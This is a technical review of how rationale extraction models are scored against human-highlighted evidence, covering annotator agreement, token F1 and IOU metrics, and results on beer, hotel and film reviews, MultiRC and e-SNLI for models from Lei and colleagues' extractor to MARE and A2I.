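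Counting a person's own vote in the majority can greatly raise their agreement with it. Suppose three people each mark a random quarter of the words without reading the text. On average, about 16% of the words will get at least two marks, and those words form the majority highlights. Each person's expected token F1 against this majority is about 0.54, and their κ is about 0.43. A fourth person who also marked words at random but had no vote would have an F1 of about 0.19. The real e-SNLI annotators clearly did much better than chance, but 0.80 overstates how well an outsider would match them.

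For film reviews, the table gives a better estimate. With two annotators, a "majority" probably means the tokens that both marked. Each person's marks then contain the whole majority, so recall should be 1 unless the two have no marks in common. One such review out of 96 would produce almost exactly the published recall of 0.989 and standard deviation of 0.102. On this reading, the precision of 0.69 is the average share of one person's marks that the other also made. The token F1 between the two annotators can't be higher than that, so a fair human reference point for film reviews is at most about 0.69.

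This problem affects the MultiRC figure less, because members of DeYoung's team highlighted the texts again and compared their highlights with the existing ones. Agreement varied a lot between examples, with a standard deviation of 0.27 for both κ and F1. Marking whole sentences makes large swings likely. For example, if one person marks two sentences of equal length and another marks only one of them, their F1 is 0.67.

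These reference points suggest that a model with a token F1 of around 0.7 on film reviews would do about as well as another person. A model could still exceed them, since it could match a majority vote better than any individual does.

Agreement on beer reviews depended on who did the labelling. McAuley and colleagues first hired workers on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, but the workers' labels matched the researchers' own on only about 30% of sentences. They then recruited two people who could answer simple questions about beer, and these two agreed with a κ of 0.93. Their version of κ assumes that a random annotator picks each label equally often, so with five labels 0.93 means agreement on about 94% of sentences. This is by far the highest agreement among the four datasets, but the annotators were labelling what each sentence was about. People who know beer might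 agree less on which words justify four stars for smell.

### When people disagree about the evidence

*Disagreeing Rationales*, a recent paper on hate speech, examines the disagreement between annotators that a majority vote hides. It uses HateXplain, with three annotators for each English post, and HateBRXplain, with two experts for each Portuguese comment. Krippendorff's α for the highlights is 0.49 on HateXplain and 0.62 on HateBRXplain. Like κ, α corrects for chance, but it works with any number of annotators. The token IOU between annotators is 0.35 on HateXplain and 0.67 on HateBRXplain, equivalent to token F1 scores of roughly 0.52 and 0.80.

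Two annotators labeled one HateXplain post, an attack on people who support immigration, as hate speech, and the third labeled it as offensive but not hate speech. Only the third annotator highlighted "culture", "refugees" and "idiot", so a majority vote discards those words. The six words that remain are exactly the ones the first annotator highlighted. Measured against those six, the third annotator's highlights have a token F1 of 0.71.

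One alternative is to give each token a graded value that reflects how many people marked it. In *Disagreeing Rationales*, a model trained on majority highlights had a token F1 of 0.651 on HateXplain, and the best version trained on graded highlights had 0.681. On HateBRXplain, where people agree more, the graded version did worse (0.655 against 0.745). The comparison used a single random seed, so the small gain on HateXplain may be noise. People also disagree about how plausible a finished selection is. Five raters gave one model's choice of words 4, 4, 3, 2 and 1 out of 5.

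Higher agreement figures can come from an easier task. *Learning to Explain* (2026) reports an α of 0.84 for SST-2, a set of short extracts from film reviews, compared with 0.46 for HateXplain. But on SST-2, two people checked highlights that a language model had proposed, and they could both accept a reasonable suggestion even if they would have marked different words themselves.

### Enough evidence or all of it

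Highlights are *sufficient* if they are enough to justify the label, and *comprehensive* if they include all the evidence for it. DeYoung and colleagues regard the MultiRC and e-SNLI highlights as more or less comprehensive. The original film-review highlights are not, so the team collected fuller annotations for the test reviews.

The meaning of precision and recall depends on whether annotators mark all the evidence or only some of it. For example, a film review might contain ten equally convincing phrases of the same length, from which a model selects four at random. If the annotator also marked only four, the model's precision and recall would both average 0.40, even though every phrase it chose was good evidence. If the annotator marked all ten, the model's precision would be 1.0, its recall 0.40 and its token F1 0.57.

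Highlights that are sufficient but not comprehensive make precision too low, because valid evidence that a model selects counts as an error if annotators left it unmarked. They also lower AUPRC, because a method loses credit for ranking that evidence highly. Comprehensive highlights remove this problem but lower the recall of a model that stops once it has enough evidence, which the length penalties in these extractors encourage.

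Jiang and colleagues encountered the first problem when they tested their model, YOFO, on hotel reviews. YOFO is a single BERT network that starts with the full text and discards tokens partway through its layers. Its prediction can still draw on words missing from the rationale, so it is not strictly an extractor. On hotel reviews it predicted the ratings for location, service and cleanliness with 98% to 100% accuracy, but its token F1 was only 52% to 58%. On beer reviews its accuracy was lower, at 86% to 88%, but its token F1 was much higher, at 79% to 91%.

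To explain the contrast, Jiang and colleagues examined some of the hotel rationales. For one favourable location rating, people had marked only "good location", while the model also selected words about the hotel being close to Potsdam. For a complaint about cleanliness, people had marked the reviewer's concluding sentences. The model selected parts of these sentences and specific details from the review, which mentions loose hair in the bathroom and dirty towels. The researchers consider these details valid evidence, arguably closer to how a person would reason.

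The annotations were also inconsistent, covering a two-word phrase in one review and whole sentences in another. But Jiang and colleagues show only three hotel reviews and don't count how often the model's extra selections were valid, so it's unclear how much of the low F1 missing highlights explain. The high accuracy may also have other causes, since the hotel reviews are longer than the beer reviews and their test set has nearly equal numbers of positive and negative reviews, while the beer test set is heavily positive.

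### Predicting from the highlighted text alone

Researchers can test whether highlights are sufficient by hiding the rest of the text. Carton and colleagues trained RoBERTa, a language model similar to BERT, on full texts and then gave it only the human highlights. They scored sufficiency as 1 minus any drop in the probability of the label the model predicted from the full text. The average was 0.85 on MultiRC and 0.77 on e-SNLI. With only the highlights, accuracy rose on MultiRC but fell substantially on e-SNLI. Training a new model on highlights alone recovered a significant part of the e-SNLI loss, so some of the fall came from the unfamiliar input rather than missing evidence.

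Sometimes the evidence really was missing. In one example from the fact-checking dataset FEVER, the claim is about the year an album came out, but the human highlights leave out the album's title. The sufficiency score was 0.005.

Carton and colleagues then removed growing shares of the highlighted tokens at random and added them back to the rest of the text. They tracked how well the model could predict from the remaining highlights and from the rest of the text. In film reviews, the remaining highlights stayed useful even after many tokens were removed, and returning a few tokens quickly made the rest of the text more informative. This suggests that many of the highlighted words each indicate the verdict on their own. In MultiRC and e-SNLI, the remaining highlights quickly became less useful and the returned tokens helped little, which suggests that the highlighted words depend on one another.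 An extractor can therefore miss most of the highlights in a film review and still have enough to predict from, but a MultiRC rationale that lacks one of the required sentences may be of little use.

Jain and colleagues ran a similar test with people in place of the classifier. They showed Mechanical Turk workers extracts from 100 film reviews and 100 MultiRC examples, all from the test sets, and asked them to choose the label. Three workers judged each extract, and the majority answer counted. Extracts chosen by the model or at random covered about 30% of a film review or 20% of a MultiRC passage, either as one continuous span or as separate words.

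| Text shown | Accuracy on film reviews | Accuracy on MultiRC |
|---|---|---|
| Human highlights | 0.99 | 0.87 |
| FRESH, unbroken passage | 0.92 | 0.69 |
| FRESH, separate words | 0.87 | 0.65 |
| Lei and colleagues' model, unbroken passage | 0.88 | 0.57 |
| Lei and colleagues' model, separate words | 0.84 | 0.66 |
| Random, unbroken passage | 0.84 | 0.65 |
| Random, separate words | 0.65 | 0.58 |

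People shown a random passage from a film review could name the verdict 84% of the time, which fits the redundancy Carton and colleagues found. If readers can name the verdict from an extracted film rationale, that is therefore weak evidence that the model chose well. Readers did somewhat better with FRESH's unbroken passages than with random ones, and much better with its separate words than with random words.

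On MultiRC, human highlights clearly helped people answer questions, and neither model's extracts helped nearly as much. The best model extracts led to 69 correct answers out of 100, compared with 65 for random passages, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

The workers also rated how easy each extract was to read. For film reviews, they gave the unbroken passages from Lei and colleagues' model an average of 4.17 out of 5 and the human highlights 3.82. However, they identified the verdict less often from the model's passages than from the human highlights.

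## Beer reviews: high agreement under favourable conditions

Unsupervised models match human highlights much more closely on beer reviews than on film reviews or MultiRC. In the first experiment, in 2016, 96% of the words the model selected for a beer's look came from sentences annotators had labelled as about look. By 2024, one model had a token F1 of 0.92 for both look and smell. But researchers trained the models on reviews they had filtered to make the right text easier to find, and the highlights mark only each sentence's topic.

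### Filtering the training reviews

Lei and colleagues started with about 1.58 million BeerAdvocate reviews, 994 of which have sentence labels. Reviewers rate each beer's look, smell, palate (how it feels in the mouth) and taste, and give it an overall rating. People who like a beer tend to rate everything about it highly. The average correlation between two ratings was 0.635, and the highest, between taste and the overall rating, was 0.791. An extractor trained on all the reviews could therefore predict the look rating fairly well from a word like "delicious".

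To weaken this shortcut, the researchers built a separate training set for each quality. For look, they fitted a linear regression that predicts the look rating from the other four ratings. They selected the reviews with the largest prediction errors first and kept adding more until the correlation between ratings in the selected set rose sharply. If a reviewer gives a beer five stars for look and two for everything else, the regression would predict a low look rating, so the error is large and the review is added early. A review with four stars throughout fits the regression well and is probably left out. In the filtered set, praise for the taste is a poor predictor of the look rating, so a model has to find the text about look to predict that rating accurately.

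Each filtered set has 80,000 to 90,000 reviews, or 5% to 6% of the original collection. Lei and colleagues left taste out of the rationale experiment because its rating still correlated with the overall rating at more than 0.5 after filtering.

The filter uses only ratings, so the extractors still count as unsupervised. But it requires several ratings of the same product, which many labelled datasets don't have. It also removes much of the reward for selecting the wrong text, so the scores may not hold for unfiltered reviews.

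### Precision in 2016 and 2019

Lei and colleagues measured precision, the share of selected words that come from sentences about the right quality. They compared their extractor with two other methods, set to select about the same amount of text. One was a support vector machine (SVM), an older type of classifier. It learned a weight for each word and word pair and selected those with the highest weights. The other was a neural network that selected the words with the highest attention weights. Bastings and colleagues later repeated the experiment with HardKuma, their model with a differentiable mask.

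The table gives precision in per cent. All the methods keep 13% or 14% of the words for look and 7% for smell and palate.

| Method | Look | Smell | Palate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random words (expected) | 18.5 | 15.6 | 12.4 |
| SVM | 38.3 | 21.6 | 24.9 |
| Attention weights | 80.6 | 88.4 | 65.3 |
| Lei and colleagues, independent draws | 94.8 | 93.8 | 79.3 |
| Lei and colleagues, dependent draws | 96.3 | 95.1 | 80.2 |
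| HardKuma | 98.1 | 96.8 | 89.8 |

The figures for random words are the shares of words that people highlighted, given earlier. *FR* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2022), a paper on a later extractor of the same name, also reports these shares.

The SVM does only modestly better than chance on smell. It gives a word the same weight wherever it appears, so "nice" counts as much in a sentence about taste as in one about smell. The neural models process each word in context, and even plain attention weights are right most of the time. The extractor's lead over attention is therefore about 7 points for smell and 15 to 16 for look and palate, much smaller than its lead over the SVM.

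Bastings and colleagues also reproduced the 2016 result with their own version of the original model, which had precisions of 94.8%, 95.1% and 80.5%. HardKuma improved most on palate, the hardest of the three qualities.

Lei and colleagues also found that an extractor could predict ratings almost as accurately as a model that reads the full text, while keeping only a small part of each review. Their best full-text model had a mean squared error of 0.0087 on the 0-to-1 scale, or a typical error of just under half a star. However, the extractor predicted all the ratings together and learned from 220,000 reviews, while the precision figures come from separate models, each trained on the filtered set for one quality. The 2016 results therefore don't show that a single model had both near-full-text accuracy and 96% precision.

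### From precision to token F1

High precision is easier to reach when a model selects little text, because it can keep only the words it scores highest. *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization* (Liu, Niu and colleagues, 2025) reports that the annotated reviews average about 127 tokens, so a selector that keeps 7% chooses about nine. About 20 tokens belong to sentences about smell. Even if all nine are among those 20, recall can't be higher than 45%, or token F1 higher than 0.62. For palate, where people highlighted about 16 tokens, the limits are 56% and 0.72.

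The published precision, together with the highlighted share, is enough to estimate the missing scores:

recall = share kept × precision / share highlighted

token F1 = 2 × share kept × precision / (share kept + share highlighted)

For the original model on smell, recall is 0.07 × 0.951 / 0.156, or about 43%. Token F1 is 2 × 0.07 × 0.951 / (0.07 + 0.156), or about 0.59. The same calculation gives the other estimates:

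| Quality | Method | Precision | Estimated recall | Estimated token F1 | Highest possible F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look | Attention | 80.6% | 57% | 0.67 | 0.83 |
| Look | Lei and colleagues | 96.3% | 73% | 0.83 | 0.86 |
| Look | HardKuma | 98.1% | 69% | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| Smell | Attention | 88.4% | 40% | 0.55 | 0.62 |
| Smell | Lei and colleagues | 95.1% | 43% | 0.59 | 0.62 |
| Smell | HardKuma | 96.8% | 43% | 0.60 | 0.62 |
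| Palate | Attention | 65.3% | 37% | 0.47 | 0.72 |
| Palate | Lei and colleagues | 80.2% | 45% | 0.58 | 0.72 |
| Palate | HardKuma | 89.8% | 51% | 0.65 | 0.72 |

These are rough estimates. The published shares of kept words are rounded to whole percentages, so 7% could mean anything from 6.5% to 7.5%, which changes the F1 for smell by about 0.03 either way. The highlighted shares also come from between 805 and 936 of the 994 reviews, probably because later researchers dropped those with middling ratings.

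Still, by these estimates, the model with 95% precision on smell selected less than half of the highlighted text, so its high precision doesn't mean it has almost solved the task. HardKuma has higher precision on look, but it isn't clearly the better model, because it kept slightly less text and so has a slightly lower estimated F1.

The limits also show that most of the missing recall comes from the chosen length. For look and smell, both extractors score within about 0.03 of the highest F1 they could reach. For palate, the original model scores 0.14 below its limit, so it also selected a good deal of text from the wrong sentences.

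### Finding the topic is enough

Because the highlights cover whole sentences, token F1 gives the same credit for informative and uninformative words within them. One review in Liu, Niu and colleagues' paper describes a beer's look in a sentence of 12 tokens, including the full stop: "pours a rather crisp yellow almost orange with a thin head." A model that selected only "crisp yellow" would have a precision of 1, a recall of 0.17 and a token F1 of 0.29. It would get the same scores if it selected only "pours a", although neither word describes the beer's look. To get a token F1 of 1, it would have to select the whole sentence, including the full stop.

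A program that sorted sentences by topic could therefore score close to 1 without any information about the ratings. Filtering makes extractors behave somewhat like such a program, because once the other ratings predict the look rating poorly, the text about look is usually the most useful for predicting it.

The topics in the reviews are often easy to separate. Many reviewers cover one quality at a time, and some start each part with a letter, such as "a" for appearance or "s" for smell. Words like "pours" and "head" also appear mostly in descriptions of appearance.

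A sentence on the right topic can still be poor evidence for the label. Liu and colleagues show a review labelled positive for smell in which the reviewer mentions light citrus and hops and then writes "not a very strong aroma". Elsewhere the reviewer calls the beer one of the best-looking they have had and praises its taste. FR predicted the positive label correctly but selected strongly favourable text that was not about smell. That selection counts as an error, and a reader looking for the reviewer's opinion of the smell would agree. But someone shown only the sentence about smell might well guess that the rating was negative.

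Agreement scores on beer reviews are therefore better evidence that a model can find where a review discusses a quality than that it can pick out the words that justify a rating.

### Token F1 from the original model to MARE

Later researchers replaced rating prediction with a choice between two labels. Liu and colleagues treat ratings of up to 0.4 (two stars) as negative and ratings of at least 0.6 (three stars) as positive. For training, they draw equal numbers of positive and negative reviews from Lei and colleagues' filtered set, which gives 16,891 of each for the look aspect.

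They also set each model to keep about as much text as people highlighted, so the highest possible F1 is close to 1. This setting became a common benchmark, and *MARE* (Jiang, Duan and colleagues, 2024) used it to compare its model with earlier ones. Each cell in the table gives token F1, followed in brackets by prediction accuracy and the share of text kept, both in per cent.

| Model | Look | Smell | Palate |
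|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, later version | 0.723 (84.0, 18.7) | 0.581 (85.2, 15.1) | 0.655 (90.0, 13.4) |
| A2R (2021) | 0.725 (83.9, 18.4) | 0.632 (86.3, 15.4) | 0.574 (81.2, 12.4) |
| FR (2022) | 0.828 (87.2, 18.4) | 0.734 (88.6, 15.0) | 0.670 (89.7, 12.1) |
| DR (2023) | 0.845 (85.3, 18.6) | 0.773 (87.2, 15.6) | 0.674 (85.7, 13.3) |
| YOFO (2023) | 0.892 (85.6, 18.1) | 0.910 (86.8, 15.4) | 0.792 (88.4, 13.2) |
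| MARE (2024) | 0.925 (85.6, 17.3) | 0.920 (86.0, 15.4) | 0.820 (88.0, 12.7) |

A2R adds a second predictor that uses attention weights, FR shares one text encoder between the selector and the predictor, and DR trains the selector and predictor at different speeds. Liu and colleagues had to adapt A2R to select individual tokens, so its low score on palate may not reflect how well the original design performs.

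The average F1 over the three qualities rises from 0.65 for the original model to 0.89 for MARE. Some of this apparent progress comes from the weak starting point. In 2016 the original model had a precision of 96.3% on look while keeping 14% of the words, but the version in this table has a precision of only 72.0%. Liu and colleagues also list a result in which the original model keeps 11.9% of the text, and its precision is still 72.0%, so keeping more text doesn't explain the difference.

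The change of task may be part of the reason, since exact ratings give the model more information than two labels. The later versions also use a different type of recurrent network. Bastings and colleagues kept the 2016 set-up and came close to the 2016 precision, so the original figure was not due to chance. On look, the 2016 model's estimated token F1 is about 0.83, the same as FR's score six years later. FR's gain of 0.105 on look over the newer version of the original model may therefore mostly reverse a drop that occurred when the benchmark changed.

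Another explanation for the jump from DR to YOFO and MARE is that both are pretrained language models that start with the full review, so neither is strictly an extractor. MARE adds a special token for each quality to the start of the text, then compares each token with the words of the review to decide which words belong to which quality. This lets it explain all three ratings at once. A word can belong to more than one quality, or to none.

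MARE removes discarded tokens more thoroughly than YOFO, in which the remaining tokens can still partly represent the discarded ones. MARE blocks attention in both directions and reduces discarded tokens to zeros. But deletion begins only after a chosen layer, when the kept tokens' representations can already contain information from the whole review. Among models that strictly limit what the predictor receives, DR's scores of 0.845, 0.773 and 0.674 are the best in this comparison.

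MARE's agreement with the annotations is nonetheless very high. In a second test with shorter rationales, it kept 13.8% of the text for the look aspect, with a precision of 98.7% and a recall of 74.0%. The resulting F1 of 0.846 is close to 0.854, the highest possible at that length.

### What the accuracy figures mean

The accuracies in the table vary much less than the F1 scores, and a higher accuracy doesn't always come with a higher F1. On palate, the original model has the highest accuracy, at 90.0%, but a token F1 of only 0.655. MARE's accuracy is 2 points lower and its F1 is 0.165 higher, so choosing between the two models by accuracy would favour the one that agrees less with people.

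These accuracies are also hard to interpret because the annotated reviews are almost all positive. Liu and colleagues count 923 positive and 13 negative reviews for look, 848 and 29 for smell, and 785 and 20 for palate. A classifier that always answered "positive" would be 98.6%, 96.7% and 97.5% accurate respectively, better than any model in the table.

This comparison is fair only if the researchers measured accuracy on the annotated reviews, which they probably did. They call it a test-set figure, and their hotel-review accuracies are all multiples of 0.5%, as they would be for the 200 annotated hotel reviews per quality. The researchers trained the extractors on balanced data, so the extractors should not favour the positive label. An accuracy of 86% on reviews like these may therefore reflect real skill, but with only 13 to 29 negative reviews, it is very weak evidence of whether a model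 recognises criticism.

### Results from 2025 at three lengths

In 2025, Liu and colleagues tested A2I, a training method that searches for text that misleads the predictor and trains the predictor to ignore it. They applied it to FR and to the original model, setting the rationale length to about 10%, 20% and 30% of the text. The table shows the results for FR with A2I and the highest possible F1, calculated from the share of text kept.

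| Quality | Text kept | Accuracy | Token F1 | Highest possible F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look | 11.3% | 84.6% | 0.577 | 0.76 |
| Look | 19.8% | 88.7% | 0.827 | 0.97 |
| Look | 28.8% | 89.7% | 0.746 | 0.78 |
| Smell | 10.0% | 86.9% | 0.669 | 0.78 |
| Smell | 19.4% | 89.7% | 0.712 | 0.89 |
| Smell | 30.9% | 83.2% | 0.551 | 0.67 |
| Palate | 9.7% | 84.8% | 0.626 | 0.88 |
| Palate | 19.2% | 86.0% | 0.537 | 0.79 |
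| Palate | 29.1% | 85.1% | 0.442 | 0.60 |

Much of the variation in F1 comes from rationale length. When the model selects 28.8% of the text, it finds 95% of the highlighted tokens for look, but its F1 is lower than at 19.8% because it has to select text that nobody highlighted. For palate, where people highlighted the least, F1 falls each time the rationale gets longer. Reporting only the 20% setting would make look seem far easier than palate (0.827 against 0.537), even though palate scores slightly higher at the 10% setting.

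A2I improved token F1 by 0.009 to 0.090 in all nine settings, for both FR and the original model. All these runs used the same random seed, so the smaller gains could be noise, but chance alone is unlikely to explain improvements in all 18 comparisons.

Single runs can also produce odd results. When the original model kept 20.7% of the text for smell instead of 10.0%, its F1 fell from 0.637 to 0.498, even though the highest possible score rose. Its precision fell from 81.3% to 43.6%, so the second training run had learned a worse selection rather than adding text to the first one.

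Two earlier methods, YOFO and MARE, score higher than A2I at the lengths people highlighted, though Liu and colleagues don't compare A2I with either. A2I's contribution is that it consistently improves extractors whose predictor sees only the selected words.

Using BERT made agreement much worse. When selecting about 10% of the text, FR with A2I had token F1 scores of 0.336, 0.405 and 0.333 for look, smell and palate with BERT, compared with 0.577, 0.669 and 0.626 with a smaller recurrent network. The original model with BERT scored 0.200 on look, with a precision of 48.7% and a recall of 11.7%. The BERT runs left out the penalty for breaking up phrases, which may account for part of the drop, since unbroken selections better match highlights that cover whole sentences. BERT can't be the whole explanation, because MARE also builds on a model of this kind.

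### A comparison with Llama 3.1 8B

Liu and colleagues also compared A2I with Llama 3.1 8B, a general-purpose language model with 8 billion parameters. In one test, they prompted the model with one negative and one positive review, each with its highlighted evidence, and had it produce a label and a rationale for a new review. In the other, they fine-tuned it on the labels but not on human highlights.

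| Model | Look | Smell | Palate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, two examples in the prompt | 0.157 | 0.206 | 0.164 |
| Llama, fine-tuned on labels | 0.602 | 0.598 | 0.504 |
| FR with A2I, about 10% of text | 0.577 | 0.669 | 0.626 |
| FR with A2I, about 20% of text | 0.827 | 0.712 | 0.537 |

The length of Llama's answers wasn't controlled, but it can be worked out from precision and recall. The fine-tuned version selected about 9% to 11% of the text, so the 10% setting is the fair comparison. At that setting, Llama does slightly better on look and clearly worse on smell and palate. The gap on look is much larger at 20%, mostly because the rationales are longer.

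The prompted version selected about 20% of the text, with precisions of 15.4%, 17.9% and 13.0%, about the same as random words would have scored. In one published example, the model was asked about a beer's appearance but seems to have answered about overall opinion. It described the tone of the whole review as positive and quoted praise for the taste, the aftertaste and the carbonation. Such misreadings may explain the low precision.

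This problem may be specific to the beer task or its prompt. On hotel reviews, the same two-example method had token F1 scores of 0.411 to 0.516, about as good as the specialised extractors. Llama 3.1 8B is also a small model by late-2026 standards, so these results are a poor guide to how well current models would do.

Even a high score from Llama would not show faithfulness, because nothing in this procedure forces its label to depend on the quoted words.

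### Why Sparse IB scores 0.531

Paranjape and colleagues report a token F1 of 0.531 for Sparse IB on beer reviews, well below most of the scores from the later benchmark, partly because the tests differed. Sparse IB's predictions were good, with a mean squared error of 0.016 compared with 0.015 for a model that read the full text.

Sparse IB selects whole sentences, which should help on beer reviews because the highlights are also whole sentences, but each wrong choice adds a whole sentence of wrong tokens. An annotated review of about 127 tokens has roughly nine sentences, so a model with a 20% target keeps about two. If only one sentence discusses the relevant quality and the two kept sentences are equally long, the best possible precision is 0.5 and the best possible token F1 is 0.67. A model that selects individual tokens can stop at the end of the right sentence.

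The evaluation data probably also differ, since the highlighted share is higher. Sparse IB also uses BERT, which was associated with lower agreement in the 2025 experiments, and it predicts exact ratings instead of two labels. However, tuning on the highlights should have raised its score.

The setups differ too much to rank 0.531 against FR's 0.828 or MARE's 0.925. Comparisons within the experiment are more informative. Token F1 was 0.286 for a model that penalised every kept sentence, 0.482 for one with no length penalty during training, and 0.493 for one that penalised only selections above the target. The form of the length penalty alone changed token F1 by almost 0.25, about as much as the rise from the original model to MARE on the later benchmark.

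### Access to the reviews

Lei and colleagues took their reviews from a public archive at Stanford University. BeerAdvocate later had the data withdrawn, so new researchers can't simply download it. Liu and colleagues obtained a licence for their 2022 paper by emailing Julian McAuley, who led the original annotation project. In their 2025 paper, they tell readers to ask the original researchers for permission first. Researchers who still use beer reviews mostly rely on the filtered sets from 2016, converted to two labels.

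Many of the same papers also use the public hotel reviews from the YOFO experiment. Their balanced labels make accuracy easier to interpret than on the beer reviews. People highlighted only 8.5% to 11.5% of the text. With rationales of about that length, FR with A2I predicted 94.0% to 97.0% of the labels correctly, but its token F1 was 0.573 for location, 0.477 for service and 0.394 for cleanliness. The incomplete highlights described earlier may explain some of the low F1 scores. A method that scores 0.827 on the look of a beer can still score less than half that on the cleanliness of a hotel, while predicting the label more accurately.

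## Movie reviews: accurate sentiment prediction from scattered words

Because film reviews tend to repeat the evidence for their verdict, an extractor can predict well from words that people did not highlight. DeYoung and colleagues trained their version of Lei and colleagues' extractor on the labels of 1,600 film reviews. Its predictions on the test reviews had an F1 of 0.920, compared with 0.970 for a classifier that read the full text. But the extractor's token F1 against the human highlights was 0.322, and its IOU F1 was 0.012.

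### Single words and long phrases

The highlights used for testing average about 13 tokens. To match a 13-token phrase at ERASER's threshold, a model must select at least seven consecutive tokens from it. A single selected word has an IOU of 0.08 with the phrase. An extractor that picks out words like "dull" or "brilliant" can therefore raise its token F1 by selecting words from many highlighted phrases without matching any of the phrases.

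The two scores don't prove that the model chose scattered words, though. DeYoung and colleagues' results don't include the share of text it kept, and a model that kept almost everything would score about the same. Keeping the whole text gives a token F1 of 0.351 and, if the review counts as one span, an IOU F1 of almost zero. The extractor's token F1 of 0.322 would be well above the 0.20 expected from random words if it kept a fifth of each review, but close to chance if it kept most of the text.

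DeYoung and colleagues also trained the model on human highlights. This raised its IOU F1 to 0.124 but lowered its token F1 to 0.285, and its prediction score barely changed (0.914). This is probably because the training reviews have only the original, incomplete highlights, which cover about 9% of the text. The model could learn from them to select phrases, which helps IOU F1, but also to leave out much of the evidence in the test highlights. Even a model that marked exactly the 9% that the original annotators would have marked could not score above 0.66 on token F1 against the test highlights.

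### Marking all the evidence

For the test reviews, DeYoung and colleagues hired two fluent English speakers through Upwork, a freelancing website, and asked them to mark all the evidence. The researchers checked six reviews from each annotator against their own annotations. A review took about five minutes on average.

The highlighted share of the text rose from about 9% in the training reviews to 19% in the newly annotated ones. The new annotators marked more phrases and longer ones. A review in the original validation data averages 7.6 highlighted phrases of 6.6 tokens each, compared with 11.8 phrases of 12.8 tokens when all the evidence is marked.

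Fuller highlights make high recall harder to reach. A selector that keeps 9% of a review, all of it good evidence, could have a recall of 1 against the original highlights but no more than 0.49 against the new ones. Because the new highlights are meant to be complete, low recall against them shows that a model left out evidence.

Paranjape and colleagues' results show how much the highlights alone can change a score. Two of their models kept 98% and 99% of the text and had an IOU F1 of 0.242 on the validation reviews. Keeping the whole text gave an IOU F1 of 0.473 on the test reviews. Since nearly all the text was kept in both cases, the difference must come from the reviews and their highlights, most likely from the new annotations. The score of Sparse IB, their sentence-selecting extractor, also rose, from 0.223 on the validation reviews to 0.396 on the test reviews.

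### Sparse IB scores below the whole text

This table shows Paranjape and colleagues' test results, with IOU F1 at their lower threshold of 0.1. Every model except the first keeps 40% of the sentences.

| Model | Prediction F1 | Token F1 | IOU F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole text | 0.910 | 0.351 | 0.473 |
| No length penalty in training | 0.782 | 0.246 | 0.379 |
| Penalty on every kept sentence | 0.786 | 0.235 | 0.347 |
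| Penalty only above the target length | 0.818 | 0.228 | 0.344 |
| Sparse IB | 0.840 | 0.275 | 0.396 |
| Sparse IB, highlights for 25% of training reviews | 0.854 | 0.282 | 0.434 |

Sparse IB is the best of the four extractors trained on labels alone, but it scores below the whole text on all three measures. Its token F1 is also no better than chance. If people highlighted 19% to 21% of the text, a random 40% would score between 0.26 and 0.28. The sentences Sparse IB selects carry information about the verdict, since it predicts most verdicts correctly, but they contain little more highlighted text than sentences chosen at random. Adding highlights for a quarter of the training reviews barely changed this.

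Paranjape and colleagues also tested a version that selects words. It predicted better, with an F1 of 0.935, and its IOU F1 of 0.521 is higher than the score for keeping the whole text. The IOU F1 is less impressive than it looks because the threshold for a match is low. Two neighbouring words inside a 13-token highlight have an IOU of 0.15, which is enough to count. The researchers don't report a token F1 for this version, so it's unclear how much of the highlighted text it found.

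### A review that argues both sides

An extractor can also fail at the prediction itself. Glockner, Habernal and Gurevych (2020), in *Why do you think that?*, tested a model that bases each prediction on a single sentence. Trained on labels alone, it had a prediction F1 of 0.533 on film reviews, compared with 0.901 for BERT given the full text. On the fact-checking dataset FEVER, the same design nearly matched BERT (0.901 against 0.902).

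The model classifies every sentence of a review separately. Each sentence gets one score for "positive" and one for "negative", and the higher score serves as both the sentence's prediction and its confidence. At test time, the most confident sentence becomes the rationale and its prediction becomes the label for the whole review. During training, the model turns the confidences into weights that add up to 1 and minimises a weighted sum:

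loss = sum over sentences of (weight × prediction loss)

To keep this sum low, the model has to make confident predictions from sentences that indicate the right label and uncertain predictions from the rest. This works if the useful sentences in a document all support the same label, as in FEVER, where a document contains evidence either for a claim or against it.

Film reviews often contain both praise and criticism. Glockner and colleagues show part of a negative review in which four sentences in a row are favourable. The reviewer likes the scenes between the characters Nick and Danny, calls the actors Chow and Wahlberg good, finds Wahlberg fun to watch despite some unease in the role, and praises Brian Cox's "powerful" performance as Danny's father. In the next sentence, the reviewer writes that the film "ultimately fails" because of its incoherence and overly familiar action scenes.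 Human annotators highlighted only part of that sentence.

Suppose these were the only two sentences, and the model gave the one about Cox an invented score of 4 for "positive" and the verdict an invented score of 3 for "negative", with 0 for the opposite label in each case. The model would select the sentence about Cox and label the review positive. The weights would be 0.73 for the sentence about Cox and 0.27 for the verdict. The sentence about Cox would have a prediction loss of 4.02 and contribute 2.94 to the total loss, while the verdict would contribute only 0.01.

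Training can reduce this loss by teaching the model that praise for an actor is negative, or by making it less confident about such praise. Either change harms its predictions on positive reviews, where that praise is good evidence. This would explain why the model found 93% of the negative reviews in the validation data but only 32% of the positive ones, although the training data were balanced.

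Prediction F1 rose to 0.856 when training included human highlights. The highlights mark which sentences express the overall verdict, which the label alone doesn't identify. Glockner and colleagues attribute part of the original failure to the small number of training reviews and their length. The results also varied a lot across three training runs (standard deviation 0.141).

The model's agreement with people was also very low, with a token F1 of 0.078 and an IOU F1 of 0.032. A single sentence has about 21 tokens, so even the best choice of sentence would give a token F1 of only roughly 0.25. These scores are less informative than the share of reviews in which the model gave the right label from a sentence containing highlighted text. That share was only 37%, compared with 81% for the version trained on highlights.

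In a longer example, a favourable review of the political satire *Primary Colors*, the model selected the closing sentence, "so really it's scary", instead of clear praise. Out of context, those words sound like a complaint, and the model predicted a negative review.

Keeping more text reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. Paranjape and colleagues describe a negative review of *Babe: Pig in the City* that opens by praising the first *Babe* film and mentions critics' rave reviews of the sequel. The reviewer later calls the sequel more painful than funny. Sparse IB could keep 40% of the sentences, but it still predicted positive sentiment based on the early praise.

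### A2R and noise injection

Later extractors agree better with human highlights. *Understanding Interlocking Dynamics of Cooperative Rationalization* (2021) compared A2R, the model with a second, attention-based predictor, with three earlier designs. One of these, 3PLAYER, has an extra predictor that tries to guess the label from the dropped words, which encourages the selector to keep all the evidence. All four models select words, and training penalised them for keeping more than 20% of a review or more than 10 separate spans. The researchers based both limits on the human highlights.

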